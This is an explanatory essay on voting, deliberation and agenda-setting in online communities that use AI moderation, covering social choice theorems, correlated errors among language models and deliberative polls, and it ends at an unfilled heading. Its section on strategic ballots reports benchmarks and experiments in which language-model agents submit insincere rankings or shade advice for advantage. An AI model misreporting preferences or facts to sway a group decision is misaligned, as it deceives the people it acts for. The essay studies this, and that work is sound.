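# Deliberation, voting and control of the agenda in AI-assisted communities

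## From an open question to a group decision

Online communities largely govern themselves. The members and moderators of a forum, a chat group or a free-software project decide what people may post, who may remove a post and, increasingly, what an AI system may do on the group's behalf. They have two basic ways to decide. In deliberation, members exchange reasons before a decision, and their views and the options may change. Aggregation turns individual votes or rankings into one group result by a fixed rule, as in an election. Social choice theory, the field that studies such rules, goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet and other French thinkers of the 18th century.

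Many groups combine the two. At Codeberg, a nonprofit association that hosts free software, members discuss proposals live at an annual assembly and then vote online over 14 days. In July 2026 they voted to stop hosting software written mostly by generative AI. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reported a vote of 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions and a turnout of roughly 50%. A month later SourceHut (2026), another code host, discussed limits on generative AI with its community. Its operators then made the decision themselves after further talks among the staff.

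However a group decides, someone must first settle what it is deciding about. The agenda is the set of proposals before the group, with their wording and order. The agenda setter is the person, body or system that decides which proposals the group votes on, and how. In an AI-assisted community, AI systems help members draft, summarise, select or vote on proposals, so software may do part of the agenda setter's work.

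### Six stages of one decision

Volunteers moderate a hypothetical forum of 1,000 members, about as many as could vote at Codeberg. *Attitudes, Imagined Roles, and Governance Boundaries for AI in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues) describes the substantial burdens on volunteers who run community-governed networks such as Mastodon. To reduce their own workload, the forum's moderators have installed a general-purpose language model that receives the forum's rules in a written prompt and applies them to each new post. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach "policy-as-prompt" and explains that it appeals because moderators can change the model's behaviour by editing a sentence, without retraining it. For some weeks, the model has been hiding posts that many members think harmless.

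Any member can raise the issue by complaining, but whether the complaint leads to a decision depends on people with more say over what the forum attends to. In *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that growth or decline often prompted communities to change their rules, but that change also depended on how much work the volunteer leaders could take on and whether members had a channel for feedback. The forum's ranking formula also affects which complaints get attention, because it puts some threads at the top of the page and others out of sight. An AI model that wrote the moderators a weekly summary of complaints would have a similar effect through its choice of headings.

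Somebody then has to word the question. "May the AI tool hide posts?" invites a yes or a no, while "How should the tool deal with suspect posts?" allows many answers but assumes that the tool stays. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that polls are sensitive to such differences in wording. On most forums a moderator would write the question, perhaps after some argument with members, and a language model can now write the first draft. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a platform whose operators think generative AI could draft agendas for human experts to vet. Experts can remove a loaded question from a draft but may not notice that a question is missing.

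Members have the most freedom when the forum gathers proposals. Anyone can post one, others can object to it or improve it, and they may reach a compromise that nobody had in mind at the start, such as letting the tool hide a post only until a moderator has looked at it. Proposers can also argue their case in the proposal itself. Debian, the volunteer project behind the operating system of the same name, put a *General Resolution* on language models to its members. One of the proposals includes an attack on the conduct of AI companies before the rule itself.

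AI models also write proposals. In *Creating Group Rules with AI*, Nayak, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked 20 administrators of WhatsApp groups in India to draw up rules with Meta's chatbot. Most typed little more than their group's purpose and got back 12 to 15 rules. Many were generic, but a few were welcome surprises. The administrator of a support group for people with albinism, which affects vision, had no rule asking for short, clear audio messages and saw at once that the group could use one. Other drafts lacked rules that the groups already had. One left out a friends' group's ban on explicit material, which its administrator had introduced after an incident. The administrators could fill such gaps because they knew their groups' history, but a newer member might not notice them.

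Suppose the forum collects 40 proposals. Few members will read them all, so someone or something has to cut the list to three or four. The moderators can pick, the forum's software can keep the proposals with the most upvotes, which helps whoever posted early, or an AI model can group similar proposals and write one text for each group. Any of these methods can lose an option that many members would have backed. If the model files "switch the tool off" under "limit the tool's powers", nobody can vote to switch it off, however carefully the forum counts the ballots. Tessler and colleagues see the same difficulty in AI mediators, systems that read members' opinions and draft statements for the group to judge. Voters may feel that the slate represents them badly even if the counting is fair.

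The members vote only at this stage. The ballot needs a counting rule and a default that applies if no proposal passes. Here the default is presumably that the tool carries on as before. How often the default applies depends on the counting rule. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, distinguishes simple majority rule, under which a proposal needs more votes for than against, from absolute majority rule, under which it needs the votes of more than half of all voters, including those who abstain. If no proposal gets an absolute majority, the status quo usually stays. Codeberg's ban passed comfortably under simple majority rule, but its 358 votes would have fallen well short of an absolute majority of the association's roughly 1,000 eligible members. Whoever writes the voting rules can therefore influence the outcome even at this stage.

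After the vote, the community spends a long time applying and revising the decision. Suppose the winning text reads "The tool may hide only obvious spam." A moderator has to turn that sentence into a prompt for a language model and work out how the model should apply "obvious." Members may never see the prompt, since Neumann and colleagues note that some moderators prefer to keep prompts secret so that people cannot easily get round them. Instructions from the company that developed the model are also meant to take priority over the moderators' prompt. Over time, a community may reword its rules to suit what the model can apply, and its norms then shift as the model changes. Neumann and colleagues argue that this is a risk but do not measure how often it happens. Public records give members some protection. According to Nayak and colleagues, each Reddit community has a page that shows which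 moderator changed which automated rule. Eventually a member objects to how the tool applies the new rule, and the issue comes up again.

The members' ballot decides one of these six stages, the choice from the shortlist. Members can act at the other five, but "one member, one vote" does not apply there. A moderator who words the question, or a model that merges the proposals, can affect the outcome more than several hundred voters do.

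### What a majority wants

Even at the voting stage, "the majority decides" can be unclear when there are more than two options. Suppose three members are voting on the three options left on the forum's shortlist. Under Hide, the tool hides suspect posts on its own. Under Flag, it reports them to a moderator, who decides. Under Off, the forum stops using the tool.

Ana wants junk gone quickly and ranks the options Hide, Flag, Off. Ben wants people to make the judgements and ranks them Flag, Off, Hide. Chloe dislikes AI moderation and wants the tool to do as little as possible, so she ranks them Off, Flag, Hide. If each names only a favourite, the result is a three-way tie. Pairwise majority voting breaks the tie by using the whole rankings. It compares the options two at a time, and the one that more voters rank higher wins. Flag beats both Hide and Off by two votes to one. An option that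 beats every other option in this way is called a Condorcet winner, and Flag is one here, although only Ben ranks it first.

Suppose Chloe now hears a new argument, that a volunteer has to handle every flag. She reasons that if the tool has to stay, it should at least save the moderators some work. She still ranks Off first but moves Hide above Flag. Nobody else changes their ranking.

| Contest | Chloe ranks Off, Flag, Hide | Chloe ranks Off, Hide, Flag |
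|---|---|---|
| Hide against Flag | Flag wins 2–1 (Ben and Chloe) | Hide wins 2–1 (Ana and Chloe) |
| Flag against Off | Flag wins 2–1 (Ana and Ben) | Flag wins 2–1 (Ana and Ben) |
| Off against Hide | Off wins 2–1 (Ben and Chloe) | Off wins 2–1 (Ben and Chloe) |

In the right-hand column, a majority prefers Hide to Flag, a majority prefers Flag to Off, and a majority prefers Off to Hide. This is a majority cycle. It leaves no Condorcet winner, so whatever the group picks, two of the three members would prefer another option. Each member's own ranking is consistent, but as Miller explains, a cycle involves three different majorities with no member common to all of them. The same thing can happen in a larger group. If the forum's 1,000 members divided about evenly among the three rankings, each of these contests would end at roughly 667 to 333. When there is a cycle, the order in which the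 group takes its votes can settle the outcome, and the formal results on agenda power start from this fact.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, cycles would be probable in large electorates if every possible ranking of the options were equally likely, and more probable with more options. But even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer, and people's opinions are seldom distributed at random.

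Cycles cannot occur when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed on one line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. For example, someone whose ideal tax rate is 30% will prefer 35% to 40%, and 25% to 20%. The forum's options also fit on a line, from the most automation to the least, in the order Hide, Flag, Off. Ana's favourite is at one end, Ben's is in the middle and Chloe's is at the other end, and with Chloe's original ranking all three people's preferences are single-peaked. Her revised ranking is not single-peaked on this line, because she prefers Hide to Flag even though Flag is closer to her favourite, Off. No other order of the options would make all three rankings single-peaked, because each option is now somebody's last choice, and a person with single-peaked preferences never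 ranks the middle one of three last.

The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority cycles cannot occur if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line. With an odd number of voters, the favourite of the median voter, who has equally many voters on either side, is then a Condorcet winner. In a vote between this favourite and any option to its left, the median voter and everyone whose own favourite lies further right support the median voter's favourite, and together they make a majority. The same reasoning applies to options on its right. In the forum, the median voter is Ben, whose favourite is Flag.

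Black's result suggests that discussion may be useful even when it doesn't lead members to agree on what to do. Members who still disagree about how much the tool should do may come to agree that this is what the dispute is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experimental evidence consistent with that idea, but adds that the question needs more empirical work. A good argument can also introduce a new consideration and produce a cycle where there was none, as happened when Chloe changed her mind because of the moderators' workload.

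There are four competing views on how a community like this forum should make decisions. Supporters of voting value a fixed rule that weights every member equally and produces a result anyone can check. Supporters of deliberation reply that a ballot records what members already thought, and that discussion can improve both their views and the options. Others hold that the real power lies in setting the agenda, because whoever picks the proposals has made much of the decision before anyone votes. Supporters of the newest view want AI to draft the options, since a model can read what all 1,000 members write and produce texts that no volunteer would have had time to write. They disagree about whether discussion improves decisions, whether it weakens the agenda setter, how much influence proposers have in practice, and whether AI spreads that influence among the members or concentrates it in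 whoever runs the model.

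## The case for deciding by vote

Supporters of voting often start by arguing that it gives members who never post an equal say. A thread about the moderation tool may run to 300 messages, most of them from a dozen people who have time to spare and enjoy arguing. Fluent and persistent members can still sway others in any discussion before the vote, but each has only one vote, the same as a member who writes badly, works nights or hates quarrelling in public.

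Voting also takes little time. If reading and ranking three options takes five minutes, the forum's 1,000 members spend about 83 hours in total, while a one-hour meeting of everyone would take 1,000. Once the forum publishes the ballots without names, any member who distrusts the moderators can recount them. Members have no such check on a moderator's impression of where a discussion was heading, and a language model that summarises the same thread twice may produce two different summaries.

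### May's theorem

In 1952, the American mathematician Kenneth May proved that equal treatment leads to simple majority rule when there are two options. Suppose the forum is choosing between Hide and Off, and each member votes for one or abstains. A voting rule takes any such set of ballots and returns Hide, Off or a tie. Simple majority is the only rule that meets three conditions.

Anonymity means that the result stays the same if two members exchange ballots. A rule that counted each moderator's vote twice would break anonymity. Neutrality means that if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too. A two-thirds threshold for change breaks neutrality because it favours the status quo. The absolute majority rule, which would have blocked Codeberg's ban, breaks it for the same reason. Positive responsiveness means that if Hide is winning or tied and one member then moves towards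 it, Hide wins. A rule that declared a tie whenever the margin was below 50 votes would break this condition, because one more vote would often leave the tie in place.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the vote totals affect the result. If the totals are equal and everyone switches sides, the totals are still equal, so the result must stay the same. Neutrality also requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie, the only result that reversal leaves unchanged. If one side then gains a vote, positive responsiveness makes it the winner, and further votes for that side can't take the win away.

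Any alternative to majority rule on a yes-or-no question must favor some members or one of the options, or let some votes make no difference. This doesn't make the majority wise, but anyone who wants a different rule should be ready to justify what it does.

### The jury theorem

Condorcet offered a separate argument in 1785, about accuracy. Suppose that one of two options is correct, that each voter picks it with the same probability p, and that the voters' chances of being right are independent of one another. If p is above one half, a larger group (with an odd number of voters, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach the correct answer by majority vote, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, the probability falls towards zero. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, give the formula for N voters:

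P(N) = the sum, for h from (N + 1)/2 to N, of C(N, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(N − h)

Here h is the number of voters who are right, and C(N, h) is the number of ways to pick h voters out of N. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a small gain over one voter. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

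Voters needn't be equally good. Grofman and colleagues report that in a large group it is enough for the members' average chance of being right to be above one half, and that adding members who are worse than the existing average can still improve the group's decisions. They also give the best argument against equal weight. If two members of a group of five are right 90% of the time and the other three 60%, a simple majority is right just under 88% of the time, so the group would do better to follow one of its experts. It would be right about 93% of the time if the two experts had a vote each and the other three shared one. A supporter of equal votes can reply that someone would have to decide who the experts are, and that person would then hold much of the power. Grofman and colleagues add that in large groups the ideal weights seem to improve little on simple majority rule.

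More basically, the theorem applies only where a decision can be correct or incorrect. The forum could check its logs to see which setting hides fewer harmless posts. But there may be no correct answer to how much moderation it should leave to a machine, and if there isn't, adding voters can't bring the group closer to one.

### Members who ask the same model

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A secret ballot stops members from copying each other's votes, but it doesn't make their errors independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, people who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake because they have seen the same misleading evidence. If the moderators post faulty figures on how many harmless posts the tool hides, the figures push everyone who reads them toward the same error. For this reason, *Jury Theorems* rejects the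 idea that a huge electorate is infallible and defends the more modest claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

An AI adviser can be a common influence of this kind. Suppose all 101 voters follow the advice of the same model, which is right 60% of the time. The majority is then right only when the model is, so its accuracy drops from 98% to 60%, the same as that of a single voter who follows the model.

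Most of this damage occurs even if only some members copy the model. Grofman and colleagues include a theorem by Guillermo Owen about groups with one opinion leader, which also applies to the forum. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 members follow the model, 800 judge for themselves, and everyone is right 60% of the time. When the model is wrong, its followers are wrong too, and about 480 of the other 800 are right, which is usually short of a majority. When the model is right, the correct side gets about 680 votes. The forum therefore reaches the right answer only about 63% of the time, whereas 1,000 independent members would almost never miss it. In a very large group, the majority will almost certainly be wrong whenever the model is wrong if the share of followers exceeds 1 − 1/(2p), where p is each member's chance of being right. That threshold is one in six if members are right 60% of the time,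 and one in eleven if they are right 55%.

Copying a model can also help a small group. If the model is right 90% of the time, three members who would each be right 60% of the time do far better to follow it than to rely on their own majority. But if 1,000 such members voted independently, their majority would almost always be right, so copying the model would make their decisions worse.

People do take such advice. Before the American midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of people were asking chatbots for election information, and that the chatbots got facts about voting wrong and recommended candidates.

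Members who ask different models may regain only part of their independence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven model families, all released in 2024 or 2025. Each model judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. Under a standard formula from survey statistics, that makes the nine models equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would be right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. The same formula gave about 5.8 for human annotators, so they weren't fully independent either, but were much more so than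 the models.

Newer tests also found that models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A member who gets the same answer from several chatbots therefore has weaker evidence that it is right than if independent people had agreed on it. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time would split, with at least two on each side, in about 61% of cases, so constant unanimity on hard questions is a reason to suspect shared errors.

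It is less clear whether the models' errors are already spreading into human judgement. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Spiro then took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and compared the human forecasts just before the launch with those made a few months after it. The forecasts had moved in the models' direction, but Spiro found no clear influence after allowing for people's movement towards the true outcome. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them. The same may not be true of forum members voting on an unfamiliar subject.

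### Riker: voting as a veto

The American political scientist William Riker defended voting but rejected most of what its admirers say about it. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he attacked the idea that an election reveals what the people want. He used "populism" to mean the view that the will of the people ought to be government policy and that people are free when their wishes are law, according to *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, the Cato Institute's review of the book. Riker thought social choice theory had shown that "the will of the people" refers to nothing. He wrote that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty" (quoted in Ingham 2013, *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*).

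Majority cycles are part of his argument, but the trouble can arise without one. Suppose 400 forum members rank the options Hide, Flag, Off, as Ana does, 250 rank them Flag, Off, Hide, as Ben does, and 350 rank them Off, Flag, Hide, as Chloe did at first. Three respectable counting rules give three different winners:

| Counting rule | What happens to the ballots | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first choices only) | Hide 400, Off 350, Flag 250 | Hide |
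| Instant runoff (drop the option with the fewest first choices, transfer its votes, repeat) | Flag drops out and its 250 votes go to Off, which beats Hide 600–400 | Off |
| Pairwise majority | Flag beats Hide 600–400 and Off 650–350 | Flag |

The members' preferences are the same in every row. On Riker's view, a moderator who announces that "the community has chosen Hide" is reporting a fact about the plurality rule as much as a fact about the community. Someone who thinks a Condorcet winner has the best claim would answer that the members plainly prefer Flag and that the other two rules are bad at detecting this. That is a good answer for these ballots, but it isn't available in a cycle, where there is no Condorcet winner. The political theorist Gerry Mackie is Riker's main opponent in a separate dispute over how often cycles occur. *Can Populism Be Defended?*, a review of Mackie's *Democracy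 Defended*, finds the book powerful against Riker's empirical claims and less convincing against his theory.

For Riker, the remaining case for voting was that it lets people remove officials. He called this power "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto". *Quotation of the Day…* (DBx, 2021) reproduces the phrase from a book by John Mueller. Voters may remove a good official by accident, but officials who know they can lose their posts have a reason to behave. In an online community, this argument supports electing moderators or voting regularly on whether to keep the AI tool. It offers little to a forum whose moderators appoint their own successors, even if they run many policy polls.

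### Fixed options and strategic ballots

May's and Condorcet's theorems both assume that somebody has already chosen two options. If both proposals are poor, 101 fairly competent voters will pick the less poor one 98% of the time. Supporters of voting can answer that members may also vote on a longer list, and Grofman and colleagues note that many procedures for several options can be divided into a series of two-way votes. If one option on the list would beat each of the others in a two-way vote (a Condorcet winner) and everyone votes sincerely, it wins such a series in any order. If majority preferences form a cycle, the order of the votes determines the winner. An option that nobody put on the list can't win under any rule.

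A longer list also introduces strategic voting. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if at least three options can win, any rule that always picks a single winner without using chance either lets one voter dictate the result or sometimes gives a voter a better outcome for submitting a false ranking. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example whose rankings happen to match those of Ana, Ben and Chloe. If the rules break the three-way plurality tie in favour of Hide, Chloe gets her last choice by voting sincerely for Off. If she votes for Flag instead, Flag wins 2–1 and she gets her second choice.

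The theorem shows that such situations exist for every rule of this kind, but not that they are common. With only two options, a member never gains by voting for the one they like less. If preferences are single-peaked, each member can name a favourite point on the line from Hide to Off, and the forum can adopt the median. Chloe then can't gain by misreporting, because she is already on the Off side of the median and can only leave it where it is or move it towards Hide.

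The difficulty of voting strategically has also protected elections in practice. A strategic voter needs a good idea of how others will vote and then has to work out which false ballot helps. AI could remove the difficulty of choosing the ballot, particularly if members let AI representatives, agents that act on their behalf, fill in their rankings. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. The Borda count, which awards points by rank, was comparatively easy for the networks to exploit, and instant runoff was comparatively hard.

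Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues published a benchmark for language models in June 2026. It consists of 600 elections with five voters and three to five options, under plurality, Borda, instant runoff, approval voting (each voter approves any number of options) and Copeland's method (the option with the best record in pairwise contests wins). The model plays one voter and is given its assigned preferences, the other four ballots and the tie-breaking order. A program tries every ballot the model could submit, at most 120 rankings or 32 sets of approvals, to check whether voting insincerely would get its voter a better winner, which it would in exactly half of the elections. The researchers tested four models on every election with four different prompts, which told the model to vote sincerely, to get the best winner it could, to remember that honest voting matters, or to act as an expert in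 voting theory. This produced 9,600 responses.

The paper provides reference points for judging language models, but no results from the models themselves. In the 300 elections where an insincere ballot could help the voter, a voter who is always sincere finds a helpful one 0% of the time, a voter who picks a valid ballot at random 22% of the time, and a perfect strategist 100% of the time. The random voter also submits an insincere ballot in about 93% of the elections where none could help, so a model that often departs from its true ranking isn't necessarily good at strategic voting.

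Experiments on related problems suggest that models can act strategically when the rules reward it. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had AI agents rank the partners they wanted under several matching rules. Under the Boston mechanism, which gives priority to those who ranked a partner first, agents that misreported their preferences got better matches. Under two rules that make honest ranking the best strategy, the agents mostly ranked honestly. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) put eight models in a game where an adviser has a motive to shade the facts. Without guidance, the models added a constant bias to their messages, which a listener could easily subtract. When given the number of categories in the game's strategic solution, the strongest model sent the correct vague message 84 to 99% of the time. However, vagueness usually left the adviser worse off, so the game can't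 show how models behave when a false report would benefit them.

A forum that admits AI representatives can make strategic voting harder by keeping ballots sealed until voting closes, because the models then won't have the information about other votes that they have in the benchmark. A model that has read the whole thread may still guess many of the votes correctly.

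## The case for deliberating before deciding

Chloe learned from other members that a volunteer has to handle every flag, and this changed what she wanted. A ballot would have recorded her ranking without giving her that information. Deliberative democrats think such exchanges should come before any vote. In *Deliberative Democracy*, Peter quotes an influential definition by the American philosopher Joshua Cohen, in which equal citizens justify the terms of their association to one another through public argument and reasoning. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* quotes Cohen as saying that if argument leaves people divided, "deliberation concludes with voting, subject to some form of majority rule". Cohen and the supporters of voting disagree mainly about the value of a vote held without discussion.

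### Four separate claims

Deliberative democrats make four independent claims. The most familiar is that reasons can change preferences. Much of the evidence comes from Deliberative Polls, invented by James Fishkin, in which a random sample of the public answers the same questionnaire before and after a weekend of discussion. Fishkin's *Making Deliberative Democracy Practical* (2011) reports that answers to more than two-thirds of the questions changed significantly. In a Japanese poll in 2011, support for replacing the state pension with private funds fell from 69% to 29%, which Fishkin attributes to participants grasping who would bear the investment risk. Smooth speakers can also change minds, but Fishkin replies that becoming better informed predicted changes of view, while education and wealth did not.

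Another claim is that discussion pools information. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, illustrates it with the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a jury's first ballot is 11–1 for conviction. One juror grew up around knife fights and knows how people hold a switchblade. Another has noticed marks on a witness's nose that suggest she wears glasses. A vote alone would not have revealed either fact to the other jurors, and the case collapses once they hear them. But after jurors have persuaded one another, their errors are no longer independent, and Condorcet's jury theorem assumes independent errors.

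Discussion may also produce an option that nobody had listed. The forum's compromise, to hide a post only until a moderator has looked at it, is one example. Supporters of Hide and of Flag could both prefer it without changing their minds about the original options. According to *Deliberation and Voting Rules*, Condorcet thought that a group needed deliberation to clarify its members' interests and to form coherent agendas. In *The Algorithmic Hand*, Peixoto (2025) objects to proposals to have AI extract preferences from large populations, because the best answer may not exist until people have reasoned their way to it.

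The last claim is that people who impose a rule on others morally owe them reasons. *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, by the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, uses the hard case of the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the Bush administration still felt it had to argue for the war before Congress and the United Nations. Its main factual claim, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, proved false, but critics could test it because the administration had stated it. A forum member whose harmless post has been removed can likewise ask what justifies the rule, and being told that their side lost the vote 520 to 480 doesn't answer the question.

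The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who died in March 2026, gave this idea its most ambitious form. He held that the valid norms are those to which everyone they might affect "could agree as participants in rational discourses", a principle quoted in Ehrenreich's foreword to the *Fifth Annual Legal Theory Symposium* (1999). The word "could" makes this a test of reasons, so a rule may pass without a unanimous vote. Logos' *Habermas's Case for Democracy* explains that Habermas traced legitimacy less to the will of the majority than to the expectation that a well-designed process will produce reasonable outcomes. Reasons should travel from informal public discussion to the bodies that decide, not the other way. On the forum, the thread should influence the moderators, who reverse this flow if they steer the thread towards a decision they have already made.

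Experiments that compare discussion with voting mostly test whether groups pool what their members know. Even if discussion did badly in all of them, members might still owe one another reasons.

### Fishkin's trilemma

Most people who favour deliberation also want everyone to take part and to count equally. Fishkin argues that familiar institutions can achieve any two of these three aims only by neglecting the third, a problem he calls a trilemma. He uses "participation" to mean that large numbers of ordinary citizens act to influence a decision. Political equality means that the procedure gives each person's view the same weight, so that everyone has the same theoretical chance of casting the deciding vote. Deliberation means weighing reasons together, with decent information and a balanced discussion.

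| Procedure | Participation | Political equality | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum | Yes | Yes | Weak: with one vote in millions, few people have reason to study the question |
| Open forum | Yes, for anyone who turns up | Weak: those who turn up are unlike those who don't | Possible |
| Citizens' assembly | Weak: almost everyone stays at home | Yes, if everyone has an equal chance of selection | Yes |

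Open forums are easy to capture. Fishkin's example is an online consultation that Barack Obama's team ran before he took office. Contributors' top priorities included legal marijuana and online gambling, even though the United States was fighting two wars and was in an economic crisis. A random sample resists this kind of capture because nobody can volunteer for it. But Peixoto points out that an equal chance of being selected is not the same as an equal right to take part. People who did not take part may also not accept the views that participants came to hold.

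The trilemma is milder for a community of 1,000. Fishkin says his participants take the work seriously because each has one vote in a few hundred and one voice in about fifteen. A forum member's vote already carries nearly that much weight, but in a single thread each member is only one voice in 1,000. The forum could divide everyone into 67 groups of about fifteen. In 2004 Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a paid national holiday for similar discussions across a whole country. But if only the 300 keenest members took part, the forum would lose political equality again.

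### How the two main formats work

In a Deliberative Poll, the organisers and their sponsor choose the subject. Researchers survey a random sample and invite the same people to a weekend of discussion. Participants receive a fee, free travel and lodging, and briefing material that an advisory committee, whose members hold competing views, has checked for balance and accuracy. The organisers assign them at random to small groups, each with a trained moderator who stops anyone from dominating. Each group prepares questions for experts and politicians who disagree with one another, and who answer in front of all the participants. Everyone then confidentially fills in the original questionnaire again. Democracy's *Can We Deliberate Please* notes that participants do not vote at the end, because no political authority is waiting for their judgement.

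Repeating the questionnaire lets researchers measure how opinions have changed, but someone has to choose the possible answers before the discussion begins. If a small group comes up with a better policy during the discussion, participants can't choose it in the final survey. The format therefore provides good evidence that preferences change, but poor evidence that discussion creates new options.

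A citizens' assembly leaves more room for new options, because its members write recommendations. Assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, according to *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026). For Ireland's assembly on abortion, parliament set the topic and organisers recruited 99 citizens to reflect the population. The chair chose speakers with the help of an expert advisory group. Over several weekends, the members heard from experts and campaigners, talked in small groups and voted on recommendations by secret ballot. A referendum in 2018 then removed the constitutional ban. Peixoto observes that the assembly mattered because it set the agenda, while a mass vote with no organised deliberation gave the change its force.

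Even a perfect random sample of 99 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and real samples are worse because people can refuse the invitation. Peixoto says most citizens' assemblies are not statistically representative. That matters less if the assembly only drafts a proposal for everyone to vote on, as in Ireland, than if it makes the final decision.

### Whose speech counts

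The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that discussion can reproduce the inequalities it is supposed to set aside. Sanders drew on research into American juries, where men and people of higher status tended to talk more and to lead. Equal speaking time would not fix this if listeners took some speakers less seriously. Sanders wanted more room for testimony, in which people describe their experience in their own way without having to present it as an argument about the common good.

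The philosopher Iris Marion Young made a related objection to the style of speech that deliberation rewards. People learn calm, orderly, general argument at universities and in professional jobs, even though it sounds neutral. Someone who speaks angrily or tells a story may get less credit for an equally good point. Young wanted greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to count as political communication too. Kohn, in *Language, Power, and Persuasion*, likewise argues that standards of "reasonable" speech favour people who already have power. On the forum, a member might explain that the tool hid a post about a death in the family, on the night it happened. That story is evidence about the rule even if the member never states a principle.

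Defenders of deliberation concede much of this. Enríquez and colleagues, who want more deliberation, say that town halls favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill and shut out shift workers, working parents and non-native speakers. Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) quotes Cohen accepting that the ideal procedure assumes away inequalities of power. Such an ideal can help people criticise a real meeting, but it is not evidence that the meeting was fair.

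Fishkin answers by pointing to how deliberations are designed. Payment helps poorer people attend, random selection brings in people who would never volunteer, and moderators draw out quiet participants. He adds that people from all social strata change their opinions. If poorer participants were simply deferring to richer ones, wealth should predict who changes, and he finds that it doesn't. This is a fair reply to the charge of deference, but it doesn't settle Young's objection, because rich and poor participants could all be moving towards whichever case sounded most like an expert's.

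### Group polarisation

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a problem that can occur even among equals. If most members of a group start on one side of an issue, discussion tends to push the group further that way. Ten people who mildly favour Hide may strongly favour it after talking.

Sunstein offers two explanations. People compare themselves with the others and adjust their position to fit in. They also hear more arguments for one side than the other. Suppose each of ten members knows one argument that the rest don't, and eight of the arguments favour Hide while two favour Off. A member whose own argument favours Hide will hear seven more for Hide and two for Off. It may be sensible for members to respond to the arguments they hear, but the direction of the shift depends on who takes part.

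According to Fishkin, Sunstein agrees that the pattern doesn't apply to the Deliberative Poll. Sunstein's agreement is significant because Fishkin invented the poll and holds the trademark. Confidential questionnaires reduce the pressure to fit in, while the briefings and opposing experts supply arguments that a group might lack. Random selection also helps, though less than one might expect. If the public is split 60–40, about 97% of random groups of fifteen will include at least three people from the smaller side. But the typical group will still be split nine to six, so the briefing has to make up for the imbalance. An ordinary forum thread has none of these protections, and it shows members which opinions are getting upvotes.

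### Whether to aim at consensus

Cohen's ideal deliberation aims at a consensus that rests on reasons everyone can accept. This is attractive because nobody would have to live under a rule they reject. Fishkin thinks that trying to reach agreement distorts the discussion, as when jurors who want to go home pressure the last holdout. His moderators are therefore trained not to seek consensus. If the participants do agree, their private answers will show it.

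Fuerstein (2014) suggests a way to value consensus without pursuing it. Agreement may be a by-product of trying to get the answer right, just as self-confidence usually comes from attending to something else and tends to elude people who try hard to be confident. Habermas's own view of consensus is disputed. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that Volpe, in criticising AI mediators that search for the statement most people will endorse, argued that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation.

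The political theorist Chantal Mouffe rejects the ideal more thoroughly. Peixoto summarises her view that politics consists of managing conflicts that reason can't dissolve, and that talk of neutral reasoning can hide the power of those who win. John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer propose a more modest aim, meta-consensus. Members can still rank the options differently as long as they agree on which values and options deserve consideration, or on what the dispute is about. Such agreement doesn't require anyone to give in, and Black's theorem suggests it could make majority cycles less likely.

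A community that requires full agreement before it acts gives every member a veto. On the forum, one determined supporter of the AI tool could block every change, and the tool would keep hiding posts. A consensus rule favours the status quo even more than a two-thirds threshold does, though it may feel gentler than a vote.

### Who sets up the discussion

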